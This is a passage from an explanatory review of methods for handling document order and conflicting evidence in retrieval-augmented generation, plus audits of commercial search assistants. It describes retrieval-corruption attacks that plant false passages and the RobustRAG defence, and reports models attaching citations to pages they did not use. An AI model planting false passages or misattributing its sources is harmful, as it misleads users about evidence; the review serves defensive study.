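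Stable-RAG raised the average score of Llama 3 8B across three question sets and two retrievers from 45.7 to 52.3 percent. The best competing method reached 48.8 percent. The gain for Qwen3 8B was smaller, from 48.1 to 50.3 percent.

Most of Llama's gain comes from preference training in general rather than from the treatment of order. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model with ordinary DPO, using correct answers and "I don't know" but no comparison across orders. Its scores average 50.3 percent, which accounts for about 4.6 of the 6.7 points and leaves about 2 for the order component. Ordinary DPO did better than the full method in one of the six combinations of collection and retriever.

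The trained model is still sensitive to order. In the test that kept the passage containing the answer in place and rearranged the other four, the perturbation success rate fell from 50.8 to 28.3 percent with that passage first, and from 84.4 to 73.0 percent with it last. If the rate counts questions with at least one failing order, nearly three quarters of questions still failed in some order when the passage was last. Pos2Distill, an earlier method that trains a model to handle weak positions as well as strong ones, came within about 2 points of Stable-RAG in every position.

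After training with Stable-RAG, the model declined to answer only 21.8 percent of the questions that the original model couldn't answer and for which no retrieved evidence was available.

The method adds no computation when the model answers a user, but preparing the training data takes a lot. Zhang and colleagues use about 15,000 questions and run each one with 120 document orders, for a total of about 1.8 million runs. Training then took about two hours per pass through the data on two graphics processors. Longer lists have too many orders to run them all, but the researchers report that a model trained on five documents kept its advantage with other numbers of documents.

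### Answering from each document separately

A model can't be sensitive to the order of documents it processes separately. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in RobustRAG, a system intended mainly to defend against attackers who plant false passages. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the results. If each group contains one passage and the combining step ignores order, the order of the passages has no effect.

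Xiang and colleagues give two ways to combine the answers. In keyword aggregation, the system ignores every response of "I don't know" and counts how many of the other responses contain each keyword. It keeps the keywords with a count of at least

$$\mu = \min(\alpha n,\, \beta)$$

where $n$ is the number of responses that gave an answer, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings. The model then answers the question from an alphabetical list of these keywords, without the passages. Decoding aggregation, which suits longer answers, adds up the next-token probabilities from the separate passages at every step. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

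A simple vote illustrates the guarantee. If the search returns ten passages and an attacker can insert one, the inserted passage pushes out the lowest-ranked, leaving nine genuine ones. If six of these produce the answer 1874, two produce 1847 and one produces no answer, 1874 leads by four votes. The false passage can add only one vote to 1847, whatever its content or rank, so 1874 must win. If the lead were only one vote, the attacker could force a tie, and there would be no guarantee.

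For keywords, the calculation checks which ones the attacker could push above the threshold, runs the model on every possible combination, and records the worst answer. On RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about recent news, Xiang and colleagues proved that RobustRAG would answer at least 38 percent of questions correctly under any attack of the assumed size. They mainly assumed one false passage in ten. Without an attack, RobustRAG's accuracy was 71 percent, compared with 69 percent for ordinary RAG, which has no guarantee. In trials, RobustRAG reduced the success rate of two known kinds of attack from over 90 percent to about 10 percent.

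The guarantee requires useful genuine passages to outnumber false ones. In the lighthouse prompt, the archive and the travel site have one vote each, and the other three documents should lead to "I don't know". With $\alpha = 0.3$, both years would pass the threshold, and the model would have to choose from the list "1847, 1874". The alphabetical order makes this choice repeatable, but 1847 would always come first, so a model that favours the first item would make the same mistake every time. Several pages that copy one false claim would also count as several votes, and a legitimate minority view could disappear from the answer.

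Answering from each document separately also fails when the answer depends on combining two documents. Suppose the question is who the keeper was when the lighthouse opened. If the archive gives the opening year and another page lists the keepers by year, neither is enough alone, and the right name may not appear in any response.

Larger groups help only if both documents are in the same group. RobustRAG groups passages that are ranked next to each other. If ten documents were in random order, two particular ones would share a group of two 11 percent of the time and a group of five 44 percent of the time. But groups of five leave only two groups, so one false passage results in one clean group and one corrupted group. Larger groups also bring back sensitivity to order, because the ranking determines which documents the model processes together and in what sequence.

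### Debate between documents

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) adds a debate between the separate readers. Each document gets its own agent, a copy of the model that argues from that document. After several rounds of debate, a final step combines the agents' answers. The paper's dataset, RAMDocs, mixes questions that have more than one valid answer with false and irrelevant documents. A simple vote would do badly on it, because the system has to keep several valid answers while discarding false ones.

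Debate could also help with the question about the keeper, since the agent with the archive can tell the others the year. But sharing responses removes the guarantee that isolation provides, because a false document can now affect every agent's next response. If several documents repeat the same false claim, several agents will argue for it.

With five documents and three rounds, a debate takes at least 15 model calls before the final step. *ConflictRAG* (2026) criticizes earlier conflict-handling methods, including debate, for either covering only one type of conflict or requiring too much computation.

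### Detecting and resolving contradictions

The system in *ConflictRAG* checks documents in pairs before it writes an answer. Five documents make ten pairs, so asking a large model about each would be slow. Instead, a small classifier handles the clear cases. It takes the vectors $e_i$ and $e_j$ of two documents, each encoded with the question, and combines them as

$$f_{ij} = [\,e_i;\; e_j;\; |e_i - e_j|;\; e_i \odot e_j\,]$$

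where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors element by element. If the classifier's confidence is below 0.7, the system sends the pair to a language model. This happened for 27 percent of pairs.

On a set with artificial contradictions, the two steps together classified 90.8 percent of pairs correctly. The classifier alone reached 89.2 percent and the language model alone 95.1 percent, at 2.7 times the cost of the combination. The system missed about 14 percent of the contradictory pairs. The detector may also be sensitive to document order, because swapping the documents swaps $e_i$ and $e_j$ in the formula. Averaging its output over both orders, as Cheng and colleagues did in *ECON*, would remove this effect.

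The next step depends on the type of conflict. For differences of opinion, the system presents every view with its source. For differences over time, it prefers the newest document. For contradictory facts, a language model scores each document on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. The system then weights each criterion $j$ by how much the scores differ across the $m$ documents:

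$$E_j = -\frac{1}{\ln m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_{ij}\ln p_{ij}, \qquad w_j = \frac{1-E_j}{\sum_k (1-E_k)}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is document $i$'s share of all the points awarded for criterion $j$. If the archive and the travel site both score 0.9 for relevance, then $E_j = 1$ and relevance gets no weight, but if they score 0.9 and 0.3 for authority, authority does get weight. This is sensible for the lighthouse, but the formula gives more weight to criteria on which documents differ, whether or not they predict which document is correct. In 200 cases that people had judged, the system chose the right source 82.7 percent of the time, compared with 78.3 percent when a language model chose directly.

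The main test used GPT-4o-mini for every method. The figures are percentages of answers that GPT-4o judged correct.

| Method | ConflictQA | NQ-Conflict | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 49.2 | 53.4 | 46.8 |
| One prompt to find and resolve conflicts | 63.1 | 65.3 | 60.5 |
| ConflictRAG | 68.9 | 71.4 | 65.8 |

A single detailed prompt achieved at least about two thirds of ConflictRAG's improvement over ordinary RAG in each test. ConflictRAG scored 5 to 6 points higher than the prompt, but the researchers estimate that the gap would be 3 to 4 points if part of it comes from the judge preferring ConflictRAG's annotated format. In NQ-Conflict, 40 percent of the full system's answers about conflicting opinions were still wrong, as were 23 percent of its answers where the documents agreed. The classifier identified the type of conflict correctly for only 74 percent of pairs in NQ-Conflict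 and 66 percent in AmbigQA, where the disagreements are subtler.

TCR (Transparent Conflict Resolution), by Ye and colleagues, deals with conflict between a document and the model's memory. It builds on their finding that a simple projection can separate paraphrases from contradictions. They train two encoders on groups of sentences. The semantic encoder places a statement near both its paraphrase and its contradiction, while the factual encoder places it near only the paraphrase. A statement and its contradiction should therefore have high semantic similarity but low factual similarity.

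TCR uses a small set of trained vectors at the start of the prompt to pass three numbers to the language model: the two similarities between the question and the document, and an estimate of whether the model can answer from memory. The vectors increase the number of parameters by 0.3 percent, and the model keeps 94 percent of its speed.

It isn't obvious why the factual score should work in TCR, because Ye and colleagues train the encoder on pairs of statements, but TCR compares the document with the question. A question such as "In which year did the lighthouse open?" contains no year for a document to contradict. The estimate of answerability may account for much of TCR's effect. Models replaced their remembered answer with the document's about 42 percent of the time when the estimate was below 0.3, compared with 4 percent when it was above 0.7.

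TCR's reported gains are uneven. On Ye and colleagues' own set of contradictory statements, it had an F1 score of 84.3 for detection, compared with 79.1 for the best competitor. On Natural Questions with one Google result as context, it led the best competitor by 3.6 points with Llama 3 8B, 3.4 with Qwen3 8B and only 0.2 with a 13-billion-parameter Llama.

Ye and colleagues state in the published abstract that TCR cut "misleading-context overrides", where a false document displaces a correct memory, by 29.3 points. The detailed results don't match this claim. The paper defines lower scores as better on this measure, yet for Llama 3 8B on trivia questions the score rises from 19.5 with plain prompting to 61.9 with TCR, and it rises for the other models too. The researchers may have reversed the label, but the difference would still be 42.4 points, not 29.3. Until they explain this, the results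 don't establish that TCR protects a model from false documents.

### Declining to answer under contradiction

Confidence barely reacted to contradictory pages in the health test by Han and colleagues, so they added a second signal. Their conflict-aware abstention score is

$$s(x) = (1-\alpha)\,c(x) - \alpha\, r(x)$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence, $r$ is a detector's estimate of the probability that the answer is confidently wrong, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The system answers the questions with the highest scores and declines the rest. An answer with confidence 0.95 and risk 0.6 scores 0.175, while one with confidence 0.80 and risk 0.1 scores 0.35, so the less confident answer has priority.

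The detector is a logistic regression that uses the model's confidence, two related measures of uncertainty, and vectors that represent the question and the documents. Han and colleagues trained it on 80 percent of the questions to detect wrong answers with confidence above 0.7, and tested it on the other 184. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among those the system chose to give, averaged over six models.

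| Target share answered | Incorrect page only: confidence | Incorrect page only: new score | Incorrect page first: confidence | Incorrect page first: new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 40.1 | 47.2 | 75.9 | 79.6 |
| 50 percent | 40.4 | 60.8 | 77.6 | 88.0 |
| 25 percent | 39.2 | 72.6 | 79.7 | 94.1 |

The comparison in the last row is uneven. At the 25 percent target, the confidence method answered about 40 percent of questions on average, probably because some models gave many answers the same top confidence. This difference doesn't explain most of the gain. When the incorrect page came first, both methods answered nearly the same share of questions for four models, and the new score was still about 13 points better for those models.

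A more serious weakness is that Han and colleagues trained a separate detector for each evidence condition. Conditions such as "incorrect page first" are defined by which page is correct, and a deployed system that had this information wouldn't need the detector. High confidence often means that the model has followed a false page when that is the only page in the prompt, but it is a good sign when the only page is correct. A detector trained on one of these conditions might therefore be unreliable in the other.

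One comparison, called "cross-condition", changes what the detector learns to predict from confident errors to large drops in confidence, but still uses data from the target condition. It therefore doesn't test whether a detector works without being told the kind of prompt. A direct test would train one detector on a mixture of prompts and apply it to new ones without revealing their kind.

A much simpler rule, which needs no training, could be to run both orders and answer only when the results agree. Based on the flip counts from the same experiment, the six models gave the same answer in both orders on an average of 81 percent of questions, and about 83 percent of those answers were right. With the new score and the incorrect page first, the models answered about 76 percent of questions, and 79.6 percent of those answers were right. The comparison is rough because one figure covers all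 920 questions and the other only 184, and a gap of 3 points could be chance. The agreement rule also can't be adjusted to answer fewer questions, and it doesn't help if the only retrieved page is false.

### Costs, access and outside tests

Many of these methods are impossible for someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model.

| Method | Work for each question | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
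| Vote over five orders | Five calls | Text only |
| PINE | One run, about 8 times slower with 20 documents | Weights and code |
| Set-LLM | One run at normal speed, after training | Weights |
| Stable-RAG | One run at normal speed, after training | Weights |
| RobustRAG with keywords, one passage per group | One call per passage, plus one | Text only |
| Debate | One call per document in each round, plus a final step | Text only |
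| ConflictRAG | About three calls to check ten pairs, plus calls to resolve conflicts and answer | Text only |
| TCR | One run at 94 percent of normal speed, plus two encoders | Weights |
| Conflict-aware abstention | One run and a small detector | Next-word probabilities |

The model calls for separate passages or orders can run in parallel, so they need not add much delay, but the operator still pays for every call.

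All the gains described here come from the groups that developed the methods, except for Wang and colleagues' test of averaging over orders, which they used as a baseline. The figures can't be used to rank the methods because the studies used different models, documents and scoring rules.

Two older methods scored slightly below their baselines in other researchers' tests, which is a reason for caution. Self-RAG, which trains a model to critique the passages it retrieves, scored 1 to 2 points below ordinary RAG in all three of *ConflictRAG*'s tests. Ms-PoE, which adjusts positional encoding to improve the use of middle positions, averaged 45.5 percent with Llama 3 8B in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, compared with 45.7 percent for the unmodified model. These figures may be too low, because researchers have little reason to tune a rival method as carefully as their own. A neutral comparison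 would run several of the methods on the same contradictory documents in every order and measure both flip rate and accuracy.

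## Deployed search assistants and how people use their citations

Outside auditors can measure how often a commercial assistant's answers are wrong, badly sourced or unstable, but they can rarely identify the cause because they usually can't see or rearrange the documents in its prompt.

### Accuracy and sourcing in news and health answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a large audit of AI assistants' answers about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, October 2025) reports at least one significant problem in 45 percent of answers. Serious sourcing problems, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, affected 31 percent, and 20 percent had major accuracy errors, including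 outdated information.

Gemini accounts for much of this. It had significant problems of some kind in 76 percent of its answers. The full report by the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of Gemini's answers, compared with less than 25 percent for each of the other assistants. Assuming each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35 percent for problems of any kind and 17 percent for sourcing. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the share of answers to questions about BBC news that had significant problems fell from 51 percent in a BBC study of February 2025 to 37 percent in the EBU round.

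These categories describe faults in the answer, and each fault can have several causes. An outdated answer may come from the model's memory, from a search that returned only old pages, or from the model following an old page when it also had a new one. Only the last case is a failure to handle contradictory sources.

In a more recent audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions on 16–18 September 2026 and collected the AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown above the ordinary results. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. GPT-4.1 applied the criteria, and the Overviews earned 54.2 percent of the points for accuracy and 21.6 percent for completeness. In some cases the doctors had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid,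 and 22.2 percent of the Overviews in those cases contained it.

The Overviews scored low on completeness partly because the criteria describe a full reply to a patient, while they averaged only 283 words. The pattern of missing citations is harder to excuse, since Overviews cited no source for 17.6 percent of high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, compared with 6.4 percent of low-risk ones.

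Search assistants sometimes open with a yes or a no even when the question is disputed. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) collected Google results for 11,500 queries in December 2025, including 1,000 debate questions such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. A third of the Overviews on debate questions opened this way, compared with 5.6 percent of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of these Overviews may have given both sides further down, which the count does not capture.

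### Asking the same question twice

Grossman and colleagues also sent 100 queries to each system twice and compared the sources. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sources in both lists by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap score is 1 for identical source lists and 0 for lists that share no sources. AI Overviews scored 0.66, which means about seven out of nine sources were the same.

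Three other studies used this index. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compared the cited websites instead of individual pages. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied Reddit Answers, an assistant that searches only Reddit. They sent it 10,000 questions, half from large communities and half from small ones, three times each. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) asked Google Deep Research, which runs many searches and writes a long report, the same cybersecurity question ten times on 27 April 2026.

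| Product | Compared | Overlap between two runs | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google results | Pages | 0.78 | Grossman and colleagues |
| Google AI Overviews | Pages | 0.66 | Grossman and colleagues |
| Reddit Answers, large communities | Posts | 0.60 | Goyal and colleagues |
| Perplexity | Websites | about 0.50 | *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Pages | 0.46 | Grossman and colleagues |
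| Reddit Answers, small communities | Posts | 0.43 | Goyal and colleagues |
| SearchGPT | Websites | about 0.40 | *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* |
| Gemini | Websites | about 0.30 | *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* |
| Google Deep Research | Pages | just over 0.01 | Pykälä and Kaski |

The rows are hard to compare because they mix averages with medians and the questions differ. Gemini, for example, scored lower on websites than it did on pages in another study, even though two different pages from one site count as a match when comparing websites but not when comparing pages. Deep Research's reports cited a median of 79 pages, so its figure means that two reports on the same question typically shared one or two pages. The reports agreed somewhat more on which organizations, people and products to mention, with an overlap of 0.12. These results come from a single open-ended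 question, and a narrower one could give very different results.

Small changes in wording add to the instability. When Grossman and colleagues shortened "what is" to "what's", or added a question mark, the similarity of the Overviews' source lists fell from 0.69 to 0.49 on a scale that gives more weight to the top of the list. The similarity of ordinary search results fell from 0.86 to 0.74.

Different sources could still lead to the same answer, so Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, compared the answers themselves. They chose 200 questions that call for a list, such as which robot vacuum cleaners suit a flat with pets. They ran each question 50 times on each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity with the location set to Germany, then another 50 times with it set to the United States. They collected all 60,000 responses without logging in, between 11 and 14 July 2026.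 Two responses to the same request named different first items 32 percent of the time. Even when two lists contained the same items, the first item differed in 8 percent of cases.

Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports less repetition than Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found. Rand Fishkin and Patrick O'Donnell, who run companies that study online audiences, had 600 volunteers put 12 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times. In the study by Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, two lists matched in both content and order about 15 percent of the time, by the counts they published. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap, because Fishkin and O'Donnell asked only for brands and products, while the 200 questions in the other study included facts and science. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that lists were clearly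 more stable for objective questions than for subjective ones.

### Whether the search or the model causes the change

Goyal and colleagues could trace the variation further than most auditors because Reddit Answers lists the posts behind each answer. Two runs used the same set of posts in 41.8 percent of pairs for the large communities and 24.6 percent for the small ones. When the posts were the same, the text was nearly identical in 89.6 percent of pairs for the large communities and 74.8 percent for the small ones. When the posts differed, the text was almost never that similar. The researchers conclude that essentially all the variation comes from the search.

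Their figures also limit how much the order of the posts can explain. For the large communities, the share of changed answers that had the same posts in both runs is

$$\frac{0.418 \times 0.104}{0.582 + 0.418 \times 0.104} \approx 0.07$$

Rearranging an unchanged set of posts can therefore explain at most about 7 percent of the changed answers, and some of those may be due to randomness during generation. Order could also have affected the other 93 percent, where the posts changed as well. A system that reused some stored answers would produce the same pattern, although Goyal and colleagues state that Reddit Answers processes each submission afresh.

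In ChatGPT, by contrast, matching sources made little difference. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.82 between the lists, where 1 means identical, when two runs used the same search query and cited the same websites. With the same query but different websites, it was 0.77. The remaining variation could come from random generation, different pages on the same site, pages the model received but did not cite, the order of the pages, or the provider sending requests to different versions of the system. The researchers say they cannot separate these causes.

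In December 2025, hours before Jake Paul fought Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for who had won, and the AI Overview named Paul. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account claimed that he had won. The researchers could identify the page that contained the error, but they could not tell from the audit whether the model followed it because of its position, because its wording matched the question, or because no other page named a winner. To find out, someone would have to give the same model the same pages in other orders. An outsider can approximate this by downloading the cited pages and sending them to the company's model through its API, but the product may give the model short extracts and different instructions.

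Outside observers can detect contradictions more easily when both sides are visible. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. It reports that the Overview and the Featured Snippet, a passage that Google takes from a web page and displays prominently, were inconsistent in 33 percent of cases where both appeared on the same results page. This doesn't establish which was right, or whether the model that wrote the Overview had received the snippet's page.

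### Three properties of a citation

A reader may take a link beside a sentence to mean that the page supports the sentence, that the model used the page, and that the page is true. Any of these can fail without the others, as the Marrow Bay lighthouse shows:

| Answer and link | Page supports the sentence | Model used the page | Page is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1847", taken from the travel site, with a link to it | yes | yes | no |
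| "1874", remembered from training, with a link to the archive | yes | no | yes |
| "1874", taken from the archive, with a link to the guidebook | no | no | yes |

Support is the easiest to measure, since it only requires comparing the sentence with the page. Agnoli and colleagues did this for 12,175 statements with a classifier called HallOumi, which agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the humans found support that the classifier had missed. After correcting for such errors, the researchers estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7 percent of the statements that had citations. In one Overview, a parent was told to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained this advice. Of all statements, 20.8 percent were factual claims with no citation.

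The correction is based on only 100 statements, so the true rate could be several points higher or lower. The rate also seems to vary with the subject or the method. Agnoli and colleagues mention an earlier audit of non-medical queries in which 11 percent of claims lacked support.

They found no relation between how well an Overview's citations supported it and how accurate it was. A model can faithfully repeat an inaccurate page, or give sound advice from memory while citing an irrelevant one, and either would weaken the relation. Errors by the classifier and GPT-4.1 would weaken it further, so a small relation may still exist. But the result gives no reason to treat good support as a sign of an accurate answer.

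Determining whether the model used the page is much harder. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They call it post-rationalization when a model already has an answer and then looks for a document to attach to it.

The researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model first answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset using five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and ran the question again. The phrase reappeared in 63 to 70 percent of the new answers, and in those cases they checked whether the model now cited the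 altered document for it.

| Document that received the phrase | Model cited it (percent) |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12 |
| Document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57 |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 55 |

A bare phrase at the end of a document supports nothing, so these citations probably come from matching words. The abstract reports a lack of faithfulness in up to 57 percent of citations, which is misleading because the figure is the share of altered documents that were cited and does not cover ordinary ones. The model may also have taken its answer from the right passage and then added a second, spurious citation. The experiment therefore shows that Command R+ can cite a page it had no good reason to use, but it does not measure how often the model answered from memory. Asking a model which document most influenced its answer is no better, since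 Llama 3.1 70B identified the right one only 26 percent of the time in GroupQA.

### How readers respond to citations

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025 on a public website. Visitors asked their own questions, received answers from two unnamed models with web search, and could vote for the one they preferred. The researchers then estimated how features of the answers were related to the votes:

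$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B + \beta\,\Delta)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the general strengths of the two models, $\Delta$ is the difference in some feature on a normalized scale, and $\beta$ is the weight of that feature. For the number of citations, $\beta$ was 0.209, so if two models were equally strong, an answer that led by one unit on the normalized citation scale would win about 55 percent of the votes.

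For around 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Voters apparently rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, which correspond to 57.1 and 56.8 percent of the votes. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with many links may also be more detailed, and readers preferred longer answers. The votes measure preference, not belief, so someone could prefer an answer with many links and still doubt it.

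The same pattern would be unlikely if voters had routinely opened the links and compared them with the text. Agnoli and colleagues, citing earlier research, say that people rarely check an AI Overview against its sources. The page design may contribute, because Google automatically displays only three of an Overview's sources and shows the rest after a click. The Overviews that Grossman and colleagues collected had about nine sources on average. If the only dissenting page is listed fourth, many readers will never see its title.

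### What a user can check

The quickest way to check an answer is to ask the same question again in a new conversation, since in the same conversation the first answer becomes part of the prompt. For the list questions in *Ask Again*, one repeat would have produced a different first item about a third of the time. Finding the product's usual answer takes more runs. When its two most frequent first items were within 10 percentage points of each other, eight runs identified the more frequent one only about half the time, and 25 runs did so about 60 percent of the time.

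Asking a product the same question again won't reveal an error that it makes every time. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from Karnataka, a state in India, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first in every run, while Perplexity named the same three sports every time, none of them Kambala. A user of either ChatGPT or Perplexity would have seen a stable answer. Asking both would have revealed the difference, but not which list was better. The study did not score accuracy, so it doesn't show whether unstable answers are more often wrong. The health test by Han and colleagues suggests they may be, since answers that stayed the same when the two pages were swapped were right somewhat more often than the average answer.

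Opening the cited page would show a reader when it doesn't support the statement, as was the case for a large share of statements in the health audit. Agnoli and colleagues' coders checked 100 statements this way, but they were researchers with a definite task, so their work doesn't measure how well an ordinary reader would do. The check can't detect an error that the cited page also makes, such as the travel site's 1847, or reveal that the model left out a page with the opposite claim.

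For that, the user has to look for a dissenting source. An ordinary search is a reasonable place to start, because the Overviews in the health audit cited only 44.4 percent of the pages in Google's top five results. Asking the assistant whether its sources disagree may also help, since the models in GroupQA usually recognized contradictions when Naphade asked them directly. But this covers only the pages the assistant has retrieved.

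Finding no disagreement among the cited pages is weaker evidence than it appears, because several links may lead to copies of one report. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review published a test of eight AI search tools on articles from 20 news publishers, which found that the tools cited syndicated and copied versions of articles. Finding a page that disagrees doesn't settle the question either, because that page may be the unreliable one.

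Comparing dates would have been enough in the boxing example, where the post announcing a winner was older than the fight. But the newest page isn't always the right one to follow, as the vitamin D questions show, and a site can change the date on a page without revising the content. None of these audits measured whether readers who compare dates make fewer mistakes.
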